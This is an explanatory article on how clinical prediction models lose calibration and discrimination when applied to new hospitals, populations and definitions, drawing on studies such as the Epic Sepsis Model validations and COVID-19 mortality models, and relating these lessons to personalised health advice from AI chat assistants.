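# What the validation of clinical prediction models shows about personalised AI advice under distribution shift

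## Clinical prediction models and advice based on personal records

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability that the patient has or will develop a condition. Doctors use such models to help decide, for example, whether a patient should have a biopsy. For decades researchers have tested these models in hospitals, countries and years other than those that supplied the original data, and have learned a good deal about how probabilities that were accurate in one setting become inaccurate in another.

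AI products now offer the public a similar service. A user connects medical records and watch data, asks a question, and receives personalised AI advice, meaning advice from an AI system that has the user's own records, history or profile as input. Experience with prediction models is relevant to how developers and outside testers should validate these systems, and to which errors people should expect when their combination of characteristics is rare in the training data.

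### From a patient's facts to a probability

The traditional clinical prediction model is a regression equation. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, work through one that estimates the chance of dying within 30 days of a heart attack. The equation comes from 2,188 patients, 135 of whom died, in one region of GUSTO-I, a large randomised trial of heart-attack treatments. It has eight predictors. Five of them can stay fixed for illustration: take a man with no history of high blood pressure or earlier heart attack, in the best class of heart function, whose electrocardiogram shows a typical amount of damage. Three predictors then remain:

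log-odds = −4.365 + 0.0073 × ((age/10)³ − 221.1) + 1.386 × (low blood pressure) + 0.652 × (fast heart rate)

Low blood pressure and fast heart rate each count as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. A logistic regression adds up its terms on this scale because log-odds can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. The last step turns the sum back into a probability:

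p = exp(log-odds) / (1 + exp(log-odds))

For a 60-year-old with neither warning sign, the sum is −4.40 and the probability is 1.2%. With both signs, the sum is −2.36 and the probability is 8.6%. An 80-year-old has a probability of 9.6% with neither sign and 45% with both. Low blood pressure multiplies the odds by about four at any age, since exp(1.386) ≈ 4, but its effect on the probability depends on the patient's starting probability. It raises the 60-year-old's probability from 1.2% to 4.7% and the 80-year-old's from 9.6% to 30%.

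The equation gives 8.6% for every man with the same inputs, and the doctor then treats that figure as this man's own risk. Nobody can check it against him alone. He will die within 30 days or he will not, and only a group of such men has a frequency to compare with 8.6%. (Which group should supply the number is an old puzzle in the theory of probability, the reference class problem.)

### Ranking people and getting the level right

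A test of a prediction model has to measure two separate properties. The first is discrimination, which is how well the model ranks people who will have the event above those who will not. It is usually measured by the c-statistic, also known as the AUC, which is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who had the event than to a randomly chosen person who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A good value depends on the field. Riley and colleagues note that 0.8 might be high where strong predictors exist, and 0.6 might be high where prediction is hard.

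Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the people with a predicted risk of 20% have the event.

In an invented example, a model sorts 1,000 people into three levels of risk and predicts the risk at each level exactly. A second model uses the same formula but doubles every result. It ranks people in the same order as the first model, but its predicted risks are twice as high as they should be.

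| People | Events that occur | Risk from the first model | Risk from the doubled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 5% | 10% |
| 300 | 30 | 10% | 20% |
| 200 | 60 | 30% | 60% |

Doubling the predicted risks does not change the order of the three groups, so the c-statistic is 0.72 for both models. But the doubled risks add up to 230 expected events, and only 115 occur. These overestimates do harm when people act on them. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a clinic that suggests a biopsy whenever the risk of high-grade prostate cancer reaches 10%. Such a clinic would offer biopsies to 500 of these people using the first model and to all 1,000 using the doubled model.

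A model can also fail in the opposite way. One that assigns everyone in the table a risk of 11.5% gets the average exactly right, but its c-statistic is 0.5, so it is useless for choosing whom to examine.

### Three numbers for calibration

The simplest summary of calibration is the O:E ratio, the number of observed events divided by the number the model expected:

O:E = Σ yᵢ / Σ p̂ᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if person i had the event and 0 otherwise, and p̂ᵢ is that person's predicted risk. A value below 1 means the model overestimated risk. The value for the doubled model is 115/230, or 0.5.

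The other two numbers come from a second logistic regression, which the tester fits to the new patients with the model's own prediction as the only predictor:

observed log-odds = a + b × predicted log-odds

The calibration slope, b, is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to the average. To find the calibration intercept, the tester fixes b at 1 and estimates only a. The predicted risks are too low on average if a is above 0 and too high if it is below 0. The doubled model has an intercept of about −1.0 and a slope of 0.79. Its slope is below 1 because doubling raises a high risk more than a low one on the log-odds scale. Going from 30% to 60% adds 1.25, but going from 5% to 10% adds only 0.75.

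If the slope b is 0.5 and a is 0, a prediction of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, corresponds to real odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. A prediction of 10% corresponds to a real risk of 25%. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model of death in hospital from COVID-19 that had a pooled slope of 0.50 and a pooled O:E ratio of 0.65 across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its predicted risks were too high on average and also too extreme.

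None of these measures is enough on its own. When Riley and colleagues applied the heart-attack model to the other 38,642 patients in GUSTO-I, of whom 7.0% died, the O:E ratio was 1.01 and the c-statistic 0.81, which both look excellent, but the slope was 0.72. The model was accurate for the many patients with predicted risks under 15% but overestimated risk for those above 20%. Among patients with predictions above 30%, mortality was 5 to 30 percentage points lower than predicted. Their second example, a model of breast cancer recurrence, had a slope close to ideal, at 1.10, in 686 German patients, but its O:E ratio was 1.27, meaning 27% more recurrences occurred than it predicted.

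For this reason they want every test to include a calibration curve, a smoothed line of observed frequency against predicted risk across the full range. Many researchers instead sort patients into tenths by predicted risk and plot ten points. In the heart-attack data, nine of those points fall below a predicted risk of 20%, because most patients do, and the worst errors are hidden in the average for the last point. How much such errors matter depends on the decision. Patients with true risks of 35% and 60% would probably receive the same care, and the heart-attack model is accurate between 5% and 10%, where a doctor's decision is more likely to depend on the prediction. Still, the errors were largest at the risk levels with the fewest patients, and a summary over all patients gives those few little weight.

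### Where the test patients come from

Internal validation tests a model on people from the same source as its development data. Developers may set some patients aside at the start, rotate which patients they set aside (cross-validation), or draw repeated random samples from the data (bootstrapping). Internal validation mainly detects overfitting, where a model has learned chance patterns in its sample that do not recur in other patients from the same source.

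External validation applies the model to people from another time or place. Temporal validation uses patients from the same hospital in later years, and geographic validation uses patients from other hospitals or countries. The tester must leave the equation unchanged, because refitting the coefficients to the new patients produces a different model and shows little about the old one. The heart-attack example is a mild form of geographic validation, since the test patients came from outside the original region but had entered the same trial.

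External validation exposes what machine-learning researchers call distribution shift, which is any difference between the people, measurements or outcomes a model learned from and those in the setting where people use it. The case mix (the make-up of a patient population), equipment or definitions may differ, or conditions may change over time. Because some difference is inevitable, Van Calster and colleagues object to calling any model "validated". A good result at one hospital shows how the model performed there at that time, and they argue that even good results at tens of varied hospitals do not guarantee good performance at the next one.

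Their position can sound defeatist, but it supports a practical approach of testing the model on people who represent its intended users and expecting more miscalibration the further those users are from the development data. The guide by Riley and colleagues is compatible with this approach. The intended users are easy to name for a model meant for one kind of hospital ward, but much harder to name for a product that any adult can open on a phone.

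### Two kinds of system that use a person's records

One kind of system learns from the standard codes, such as those of the International Classification of Diseases, that hospitals and insurers use to record diagnoses and procedures. A developer can order each patient's codes by date and train a neural network on a very large number of these sequences to predict which codes come next. Given a new person's history, the network returns probabilities, such as the probability of a particular diagnosis within some number of years. The network is a clinical prediction model with an unusually large number of predictors, so a tester can wait to see which events occur and then calculate all the measures above.

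The other kind is a general chat assistant. A company trains a large language model on a wide range of text, and when a user asks a health question, software places some or all of the user's records in the model's input next to the question. The records do not change the model, which answers in prose. *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (Sayres, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a Google study of its Gemini 3.0 Flash model. It compared answers written with no record, with a short summary of demographics, conditions and medications, and with full clinical notes, which averaged more than 10,000 words per person. Clinicians rated the answers more helpful when the model had either the summary or the full notes.

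Prose advice is hard to validate with the methods used for clinical prediction models. A sentence such as "this result is slightly raised and worth mentioning to your doctor" gives no predicted probability, so a tester cannot calculate the expected number of events for an O:E ratio. The tester must either ask the assistant for a number, which may differ from whatever shaped the advice, or judge the advice in some other way. It is also hard to tell which users fall outside the range of a language model's training data, because nobody can list the patients behind its estimate of how often a fast heart rate turns out to be serious, whereas the 2,188 patients behind the heart-attack equation can be described.

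Companies test these assistants in other ways. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes realistic scenarios and scoring rubrics, developed with hundreds of physicians, for grading an answer's accuracy, safety, communication, awareness of context, completeness and appropriate escalation to professional care. These tests can detect a wrong or dangerous answer, but grading answers one at a time does not measure calibration, which requires comparing many predictions with what later happened to many people.

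### What users can connect, and how many ask

OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT's Health feature to American adults with free and paid accounts on July 23, 2026. Users can connect Apple Health, records from supported US hospital systems, the primary-care company One Medical, and Function Health, which sells laboratory testing. ChatGPT asks permission before using connected records, unless the user turns off these requests.

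In January, Anthropic let US subscribers to its Claude Pro and Max plans connect Function, the records service HealthEx, and the health apps on Apple and Android phones. Microsoft's *Copilot Health*, a preview for American adults with a personal Microsoft 365 subscription, combines Apple Health data with records from more than 50,000 US provider organisations. Google started with wearables. In March, Thng (2026) announced in *Get a fuller picture with Fitbit's personal health coach* that the company's Gemini-based coach would use medical records, and Google has since turned the Fitbit app into a Google Health app that combines data from wearables, Apple Health and medical records.

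Google's *A new era for your wellness* warns that stored records may be incomplete or inaccurate, and OpenAI gives the example of a medication that stays on the list after the patient has stopped taking it. Google and Microsoft also say their products are not for diagnosis, yet Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* suggests asking what symptoms might mean and what kind of care to look for. Answering either question sensibly requires some estimate of how likely each explanation is, even if the answer doesn't include a percentage.

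OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) reported that one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users sent a prompt about healthcare each week, and that more than 40 million people did so every day. By July, the number of people doing so each week had passed 300 million. If these users resembled the general population, about 300,000 of them would have a combination of characteristics found in one person in 1,000. Microsoft reports well over 50 million health questions a day across its consumer products.

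The survey firm SSRS polled 1,343 US adults for the health-policy organisation KFF in February and March 2026, and 32% said they turned to AI for health information and advice. Of those users, 41% had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes, which is 13% of all adults. The poll doesn't measure how many people now connect a whole record, because a single test result counted as an upload and OpenAI did not open its feature until July. In June, the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults why they use chatbots for health, and 1,306 gave at least one reason. Pew had not yet weighted this count to match the population.

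Apple announced on November 15, 2026 that it would recruit 200,000 Americans for a much larger study of how people interact with conversational health tools (Landi, 2026, in *HLTH26*).

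## How much performance is lost in new hospitals and populations

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use medical-records software from Epic Systems, which built a model to warn staff which patients were developing sepsis. The Epic Sepsis Model was a logistic regression based on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. It scored each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour and alerted staff when the score reached a threshold their hospital had chosen. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

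Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, had supplied none of the development data. Researchers there tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. They found a c-statistic of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. With an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. If they had re-examined patients after every high score to look for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have needed 109 examinations per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

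Epic replied that hospitals have to tune the model before using it, and that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to flag more possible cases (reported in Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). This is a fair point about the number of false alarms, but it doesn't explain the low c-statistic, which takes every possible threshold into account.

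Epic's other, stronger argument was that sepsis has no single accepted definition, as its spokesperson said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated each one from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but thought its definition too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

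Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much such choices matter, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The c-statistic was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also dropped scores from after staff had ordered a first test or treatment for suspected sepsis. Antibiotic orders were among the model's predictors, so some of its apparent skill came from flagging patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis. The gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's therefore reflects both a change of hospital and a difference in what each side counted.

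A study that applies one method to several hospitals avoids much of this problem. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes such a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. The model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people, and that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severe cases.

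Models do not always perform worse in hospitals with sicker patients. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of several ovarian cancer models at 17 centres in seven countries, in which 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% elsewhere. The c-statistics were higher at the specialist centres (0.90 to 0.95) than at the others (0.85 to 0.93). Nobody could have predicted the direction of the change from case severity alone.

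### Tests of the newer version

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which combines many decision trees and uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. Each health system can retrain it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems.

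The old version's results are the clearest evidence of how a change of hospital affects performance. The same fixed equation, judged by the same definition of sepsis, had a c-statistic of 0.65 at one health system and 0.84 at another. Epic's figures and Michigan's could therefore each have been reasonable for some hospital.

The new version did better than the old one at all four, but still varied:

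| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | c-statistic | Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | Patients with an alert who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The c-statistic was again lower at the two health systems with the most sepsis. Thresholds matter more in daily use. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, because a score of 37 does not mean the same thing in both places. These differences remained after all four health systems had retrained the model on their own patients, so the study does not measure how well an unadapted copy performs.

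*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested an unadapted copy on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. With the usual method of counting one score per stay, its c-statistic was 0.86, similar to that of the retrained copies. But that method uses the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else, so the tester has to know the outcome before choosing which score to count. When the researchers instead tested every hour whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the c-statistic was 0.62, and false alerts rose from six to 24 for every correct one.

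The definition of sepsis also mattered. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, silently ran a locally trained copy of the model over 198,494 encounters in the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. The same scores gave a c-statistic of 0.94 under Medicare's definition, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the CDC's. The choice of patients made a larger difference. Under Sepsis-3, the c-statistic was only 0.75 among people admitted through the emergency department. Emergency patients who went home made up 68% of encounters, and they helped raise the overall figure to 0.89 because few of them had sepsis.

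Some models perform well in new hospitals. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) evaluated Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke Health in North Carolina, in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. Its c-statistic over 205,005 encounters was between 0.906 and 0.960.

Researchers at Northwell Health in New York combined 22 external validations of Epic's machine-learning models, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* lists the average c-statistics as 0.65 for the sepsis model, 0.70 for readmission, 0.76 for end-of-life care, 0.79 for sudden deterioration and 0.62 for missed appointments. All five were below Epic's own figures, three of them by more than Epic's margin of error. Epic objected that most of the studies tested first-generation models. This objection is sound for sepsis, because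 the review's search ended in August 2025, before the large 2026 tests of the second version appeared.

### Cardiovascular models in more and less similar patients

The Tufts PACE registry lists 1,382 prediction models for cardiovascular disease from papers published between 1990 and early 2015. Its researchers searched for external validations up to March 2017 and found 2,030 of them, but these covered only 42% of the models. They measured the loss on a scale that treats chance as the bottom:

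percentage change = 100 × (c at validation − c at development) / (c at development − 0.5)

On this scale, a model whose c-statistic falls to 0.5, which is no better than chance, has lost 100% of its discrimination. A fall from 0.80 to 0.74 is a loss of 20%, because the model was 0.30 better than chance and is now 0.24 better.

The median performance loss was 11.1%. The median c-statistic was 0.77 in the development data and 0.73 in the new patients. For the ten most common conditions, clinicians also judged how closely each group of new patients resembled the original one, comparing setting, entry criteria, treatments, period and length of follow-up.

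| Resemblance to the development patients | Validations | Median c-statistic | Median change | Middle half of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 123 | 0.78 | −3.7% | −13.2% to +3.1% |
| Moderate | 862 | 0.75 | −9.0% | −27.6% to +3.9% |
| Distant | 717 | 0.70 | −17.2% | −42.3% to 0% |

For a model that starts at 0.77, the three median losses would bring the c-statistic to about 0.76, 0.75 and 0.72. These losses are modest and increase as the new population differs more from the original one. In the most distant groups, however, a quarter of the validations lost more than 42% of the model's advantage over chance (last column), while another quarter lost nothing. Similarity to the original population therefore helps to predict the average loss but is a poor guide to the loss at any one hospital. The most frequently tested model, the Logistic EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart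 surgery, had c-statistics from 0.48 to 0.90 across 94 validations.

Models also kept about ten percentage points more of their advantage when the developers reported the validation in the same paper as the model than when other researchers published it separately.

Van Calster and colleagues cite a much larger loss, from an external validation of 104 cardiovascular models. The median c-statistic was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in the new patients, a loss of 46% on the Tufts scale. The new patients came from clinical trials, whose entry rules tend to select similar people, and this makes them hard to rank by risk. Adjusting for this raised the median to 0.68, so the similarity of the patients explained about a third of the drop. The remaining loss of about 31% is still well above the Tufts median. This may be because published validations are skewed towards favourable results, though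 using trial data could also have lowered the c-statistics here in ways the adjustment missed.

All these figures describe how well models rank patients by risk. The Tufts researchers could not calculate equivalent figures for calibration, because only 53% of the validations reported any measure of it, and those measures were often hard to interpret. Van Calster and colleagues consider calibration more fragile than ranking when a model moves to a new place or time, so the predicted risks probably lose more accuracy than the c-statistics suggest.

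### The range to expect at the next hospital

One set of COVID-19 studies did measure calibration at many sites. *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* tested eight models on the records of 46,914 hospital patients in 18 countries. One of them, the Wang model, is the model described earlier that had a pooled O:E ratio of 0.65 across 24 cohorts. The average age in those cohorts ranged from 45 to 71.

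The 95% prediction interval for its O:E ratio ran from 0.23 to 1.89. This is the range in which the ratio at one further hospital is likely to fall. It stays wide however many hospitals the researchers add, because the ratio varies between hospitals. A confidence interval would narrow as they added hospitals, because it shows how precisely they know the average ratio.

Suppose the model predicts 100 deaths among the first few hundred patients at the next hospital to adopt it. The interval means the actual number could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 189. If the model gives these patients an average risk of 20%, their real average risk could be below 5% or close to 38%, so a doctor there would not know whether to adjust the predictions up or down.

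Multiplying every predicted risk by 0.65 would make the model right on average across the 24 cohorts, but the hospital's own ratio could then be anywhere from about 0.35 to 2.9, so it needs to count deaths among its own patients. A company that offers one product to a whole country has the same problem, since its predictions can be right on average but far too high in some places and too low in others.

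The prediction interval for the calibration slope was 0.34 to 0.66. The whole interval is below 1, so the next hospital can expect the model's predictions to be too extreme even before it collects any data. The prediction interval for the c-statistic was 0.63 to 0.87.

The Wang model is a severe case and concerns a new disease whose treatment was changing quickly. The 4C Mortality score, a British model for the same outcome, performed much better in validation. *Prospective validation of the 4C prognostic models for adults hospitalised with COVID-19* tested it on 76,588 patients at 306 hospitals in England, Scotland and Wales during the second wave. The c-statistic was 0.78, the calibration slope 1.09 and the calibration intercept 0.12, so the predicted risks were only slightly too low. This test covered a later period within one country, whereas the Wang model was tested in 16 countries.

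### Schizophrenia models that failed in other trials

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Chekroud and colleagues used data from five placebo-controlled trials with 1,513 participants to try to predict which people with schizophrenia would respond to antipsychotic drugs. According to the University of Cologne's *Clinical predictive models created by AI are accurate but study-specific*, the models were highly accurate within the trial they were trained on but no better than chance outside it. Training on several trials together did not help.

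The researchers' explanation was that the trials differed too much from one another. That was plausible, because the average age was 15 in one and nearly 70 in another. If the researchers were right, even a careful test within one study would be almost no help in predicting how well a model would work for the next group of patients.

*The path toward generalizable clinical prediction models* (Hieronymus et al., 2024) offered a different explanation, that the models had too many predictors for so few patients. One model used 217 predictors, which makes overfitting likely. The average balanced accuracy in the *Science* paper was 0.54, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of patients with the outcome whom the model identifies and the share of patients without it whom the model rules out.

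The same group tested this explanation in Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*. They randomly mixed patients from 18 placebo-controlled trials, including the original five, so that differences between trials could not cause a failure. They then trained models on samples as small as the original ones, using 33 predictors: age, sex, drug or placebo, and the 30 items of a standard symptom scale. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.61. Adding 104 invented predictors with no relation to the outcome lowered this to 0.53. Adding 184 invented predictors to a penalised regression lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.58 to 0.54.

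They also reintroduced the differences between trials by training on 17 trials and testing on the one left out. For 16 of the 18 trials, the result was within the range expected if the trials were interchangeable. A combination of models trained on 4,384 patients had a balanced accuracy of 0.68 on three further trials, which had no placebo group.

The reply has the better evidence about what went wrong. Its researchers reproduced the failure without any differences between trials, then largely avoided it with the differences present. Their experiment does not prove that the original models failed for the same reason, because its 184 invented predictors were pure noise, whereas Chekroud and colleagues had used real measurements. All the trials also came from one company and tested two closely related drugs, risperidone and paliperidone, so a model's success across these trials does not show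 that it would work in an ordinary clinic.

The reply does not restore the original accuracy either. A balanced accuracy of 0.60 to 0.68 is well below what a doctor would need to choose a drug for one patient. The part of the *Science* paper that still holds is its warning about testing in a single study, where overfitting can be mistaken for predictive accuracy.

### Most models never get an outside test

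All these results come from models that researchers chose to test. Arshi, Cowley and colleagues (2025) estimated how rare such testing is in *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models*. They randomly sampled 109 papers published from 1995 to 2020 across all fields of medicine, each presenting a new regression model, and searched the later papers that cited them. Eighteen of the 109 models (17%) were externally validated after publication, and another seven were externally validated only in the original paper. Researchers who had no part in developing the model had tested only ten of the 109. The estimated probability of an external validation within ten years was 16%, so waiting longer would add little.

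The researchers wrote to the developers of all 109 models and heard back about 34. Clinicians had used 17 of these in practice, at a median of five sites, but only four of the 17 had been externally validated after publication. None had a published study of whether using the model improved decisions or patients' health. The sample of replies is small, and developers whose models are in use may have been more willing to answer, so clinicians have probably used fewer than half of the 109 models.

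Papers that presented their model in a usable form, such as an equation or a scoring sheet, had about four times the rate of later validation as papers that did not. The estimate is rough (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 11.2), but the direction makes sense because it is hard to test a model without being able to run it.

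## Why risk estimates go wrong in a new setting

When a model's probabilities are wrong in a new hospital, the error alone is not enough to identify the cause. An O:E ratio of 0.6 could mean that the new hospital gives better care, its laboratory uses different equipment, or the developers fitted the model to too few patients. The table lists seven causes and their usual effects, though several often act together. Prognosis here means predicting a future event, and diagnosis means detecting a condition the patient already has.

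| Cause | c-statistic | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different case mix | Changes for prognosis, steadier for diagnosis | Steadier for prognosis, shifts for diagnosis | Near 1 |
| Different baseline risk | Nearly unchanged | Shifts | Near 1 |
| Different predictor effects | Falls if effects are weaker | Can shift | Below 1 if effects are weaker, above 1 if stronger |
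| Different measurement | Falls if readings are noisier | Shifts if readings run high or low | Below 1 if noisier, above 1 if more precise |
| Shortcuts in the data | Falls, sometimes to 0.5 | Hard to predict | Falls towards 0 |
| Passage of time | Often steady | Drifts, often below 0 | Varies |
| Overfitting | Lower than in the development data | Often near 0 | Below 1 |

### Case mix

Hospitals that admit patients under the same rules still see different kinds of patients. In the ovarian tumour study described earlier, the average age at the nine largest centres ranged from 43 to 56, and the median tumour diameter from 49 to 70 mm.

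The effect of such a difference depends on whether the predictors cause the outcome or the outcome causes the predictors, according to *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024). In most prognosis the predictors help to cause the outcome, as age and cholesterol do for heart attacks. A new case mix then means a different spread of ages and cholesterol levels. If people with the same values have the same risk everywhere, the model's probabilities stay correct, but its c-statistic changes because the new patients are more or less alike. In most diagnosis the disease causes the symptoms, so a new case mix means that more or fewer people have the disease. The symptoms are still as common among sick people, and among healthy people, as they were. The model therefore ranks patients as well as before, but the same symptoms now imply a different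 probability of disease.

In one of van Amsterdam's simulations, a diagnostic test result averages 0 in healthy people and 1 in people with the disease, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The disease affects 20% of people in a screening programme, 33% in general practice and 50% in a hospital. The c-statistic is 0.76 in all three settings. But a result of 0.5 is equally likely in both groups, so the correct probability of disease for a person with that result is the local rate of 20%, 33% or 50%.

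The same arithmetic applies to the ovarian tumours. At the specialist cancer centres 26% of tumours were malignant, compared with 10% elsewhere, so the odds of malignancy were 0.35 and 0.11, a ratio of about 3.2. If the centres differed only in how many tumours were malignant, a model that was accurate at the specialist centres would give odds 3.2 times too high at the others. A woman with a predicted risk of 30% at one of those other centres would have a real risk of 12%. The calibration intercept would be about −1.15 and the slope 1. Developers can reduce this error by using the type of centre as a predictor, as Van Calster and colleagues suggest.

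The c-statistics were higher at the specialist centres. A difference in the share of cancers would not have changed them, so the centres must have differed in other ways too. Perhaps the cancers that reach a specialist are easier to recognise.

The Wells score for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg, underestimated the risk for low-scoring patients in primary care (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016, *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*). In the hospital outpatients on whom the score was developed, 3% of the low-risk group had a clot. In primary care the figure was 12%, too high for a doctor to rule out a clot based on a low score. The case mix had changed because the two settings had different rules for which patients counted as suspected cases.

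Van Amsterdam also tested the theory on the Tufts registry of cardiovascular models. As predicted, the c-statistics of prognostic models varied more at validation than those of diagnostic models. This is weak support, because only 16 of the 1,170 usable validations were of diagnostic models. The theory requires a model that is accurate at every level of risk to begin with. The heart-attack model described earlier overestimated the higher risks, so its average error would be larger at a hospital with sicker patients, even if each type of patient had the same risk as before.

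### Baseline risk

Two patients with the same values for a model's predictors can have different risks because they are in different hospitals. A hospital's baseline risk is the risk its patients have at given predictor values, and it depends on things the model leaves out. Riley, Ensor and colleagues mention standards of care and screening programmes that find disease earlier.

Austin, van Klaveren and colleagues (2017), in *Validation of prediction models*, separated baseline risk from the effects of the predictors. They studied 14,857 people admitted with heart failure to 90 hospitals in Ontario, using a model that estimates the risk of death within a year from 11 predictors. To compare hospitals, they calculated the risk for one reference patient, who had average age, blood pressure, breathing rate and blood urea and none of the model's seven yes-or-no risk factors. This patient's risk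 was 22% at a typical hospital, and between 16.8% and 29.0% at 95% of hospitals.

A model that predicted an average risk of 22% at every hospital would be about seven percentage points too low where the actual rate is highest and five too high where it is lowest. It would still rank the patients within each hospital in the same order, because a change in baseline risk adds the same amount to every patient's log-odds.

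The predictors had much the same effects across hospitals. The researchers could test nine of them for variation between hospitals, and only the effect of low blood sodium varied detectably. But the whole model's slope ranged from 0.76 to 1.26 across 95% of hospitals, and the researchers warned that even this dataset may have been too small for some of their tests. The odds of death were also 11% lower in 2004–05 than in 1999–2001 for patients with the same predictor values.

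### Predictor effects

Sometimes a predictor has a stronger or weaker effect in the new setting than it has in the model. In the heart-attack equation, low blood pressure multiplies the odds of death by four. Suppose a new hospital treats these patients so well that it only doubles the odds. The model would still predict a 30% risk for an 80-year-old with low blood pressure and a normal heart rate, but the real risk would be about 18%. Its prediction of 9.6% for an 80-year-old with neither warning sign would still be correct. Only the higher predictions would be too high, so the slope would fall below 1. The model would also rank patients less accurately, because it gives low blood pressure too much weight relative to age.

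Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, found that the risk attached to an urgent operation stayed relatively stable over the years. But they found that poor function of the left ventricle (the heart's main pumping chamber) and surgery on the aorta in the chest came to carry less risk than the original model assigned.

The evidence from Ontario is weaker. Cirrhosis multiplied the odds of death by 2.98 in the first period and by 1.12 in the second, but this was the only significant result among 11 tests, and 11 independent tests would produce at least one by chance about 43% of the time. The statistical evidence that the effect of low sodium varied between hospitals was somewhat stronger. In 95% of hospitals, its effect on the odds was between 0.57 and 1.80 times the average.

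### Measurement

A model receives recorded values, and two places can record the same patient differently. The Wells score for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs, includes an item on whether the doctor considers every other diagnosis less likely than a clot. Van Calster and colleagues report a kappa of 0.50 for agreement between doctors on this item, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For the whole score, two studies found kappas of 0.38 and 0.47. The same patient can therefore get different risk estimates depending on which doctor fills in the form.

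Clinicians also differ in how they record facts that sound objective. In a group of 40 clinicians who examined 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, the share of patients each clinician recorded as using hormone therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20%. A later survey found that the clinicians with high rates had asked more thoroughly and that clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormone therapy.

In *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022) simulated a million people to see how different kinds of measurement difference affect predictions. Readings that were consistently too high made the average prediction too high but hardly affected the ranking of people by risk. Random error mainly harmed the ranking, and across all scenarios the c-statistic ranged from 0.74 down to 0.58. They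 give the example of a diabetes model that is tested with heights and weights measured at a medical examination but might later be used with self-reported ones.

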